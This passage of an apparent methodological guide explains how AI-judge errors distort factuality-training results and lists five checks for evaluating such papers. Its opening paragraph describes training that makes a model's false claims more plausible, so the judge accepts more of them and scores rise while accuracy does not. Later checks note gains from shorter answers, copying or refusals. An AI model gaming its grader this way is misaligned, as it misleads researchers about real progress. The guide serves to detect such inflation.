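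Random judging errors mostly make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If training raises the share of true claims from 60% to 80%, the score rises only from 77% to 86%. The greater danger is that training changes the model's false claims, for example by making them more plausible. If the judge then accepts 70% of them, the score rises from 77% to 85% even though the share of true claims is still 60%.

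A judge's high accuracy on one benchmark doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on another. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction about which words are wrong can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

### Five checks for a new paper

1. **Use an independent judge.** The judge should be a different model from the one that labelled the training data, and researchers should have compared it with people on similar texts. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 examples by hand to tune the judge's prompt and another 108 to test it. They compared several judges, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, before choosing one.
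2. **Test on natural errors.** Count the errors in the model's ordinary output, preferably including types that the training negatives did not contain. Success at spotting new injected errors is not enough.
3. **Match length and copying.** The paper should report the number of claims per answer and, for summaries, coverage or density. If either has changed, compare the trained model with a control that writes equally short answers or copies equally often.
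4. **Measure omissions.** For long answers, look for recall against a list of important facts, along with the number of refusals. For summaries, look for human ratings of relevance or informativeness.
5. **Include a supervised baseline.** Train the same starting model on the chosen texts alone, with the same prompts and a comparable search for good settings. Any gain beyond this baseline is evidence that the negatives helped. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, precision on biographies was 35.3% after the supervised stage and 34.2% after the reinforcement learning that followed.
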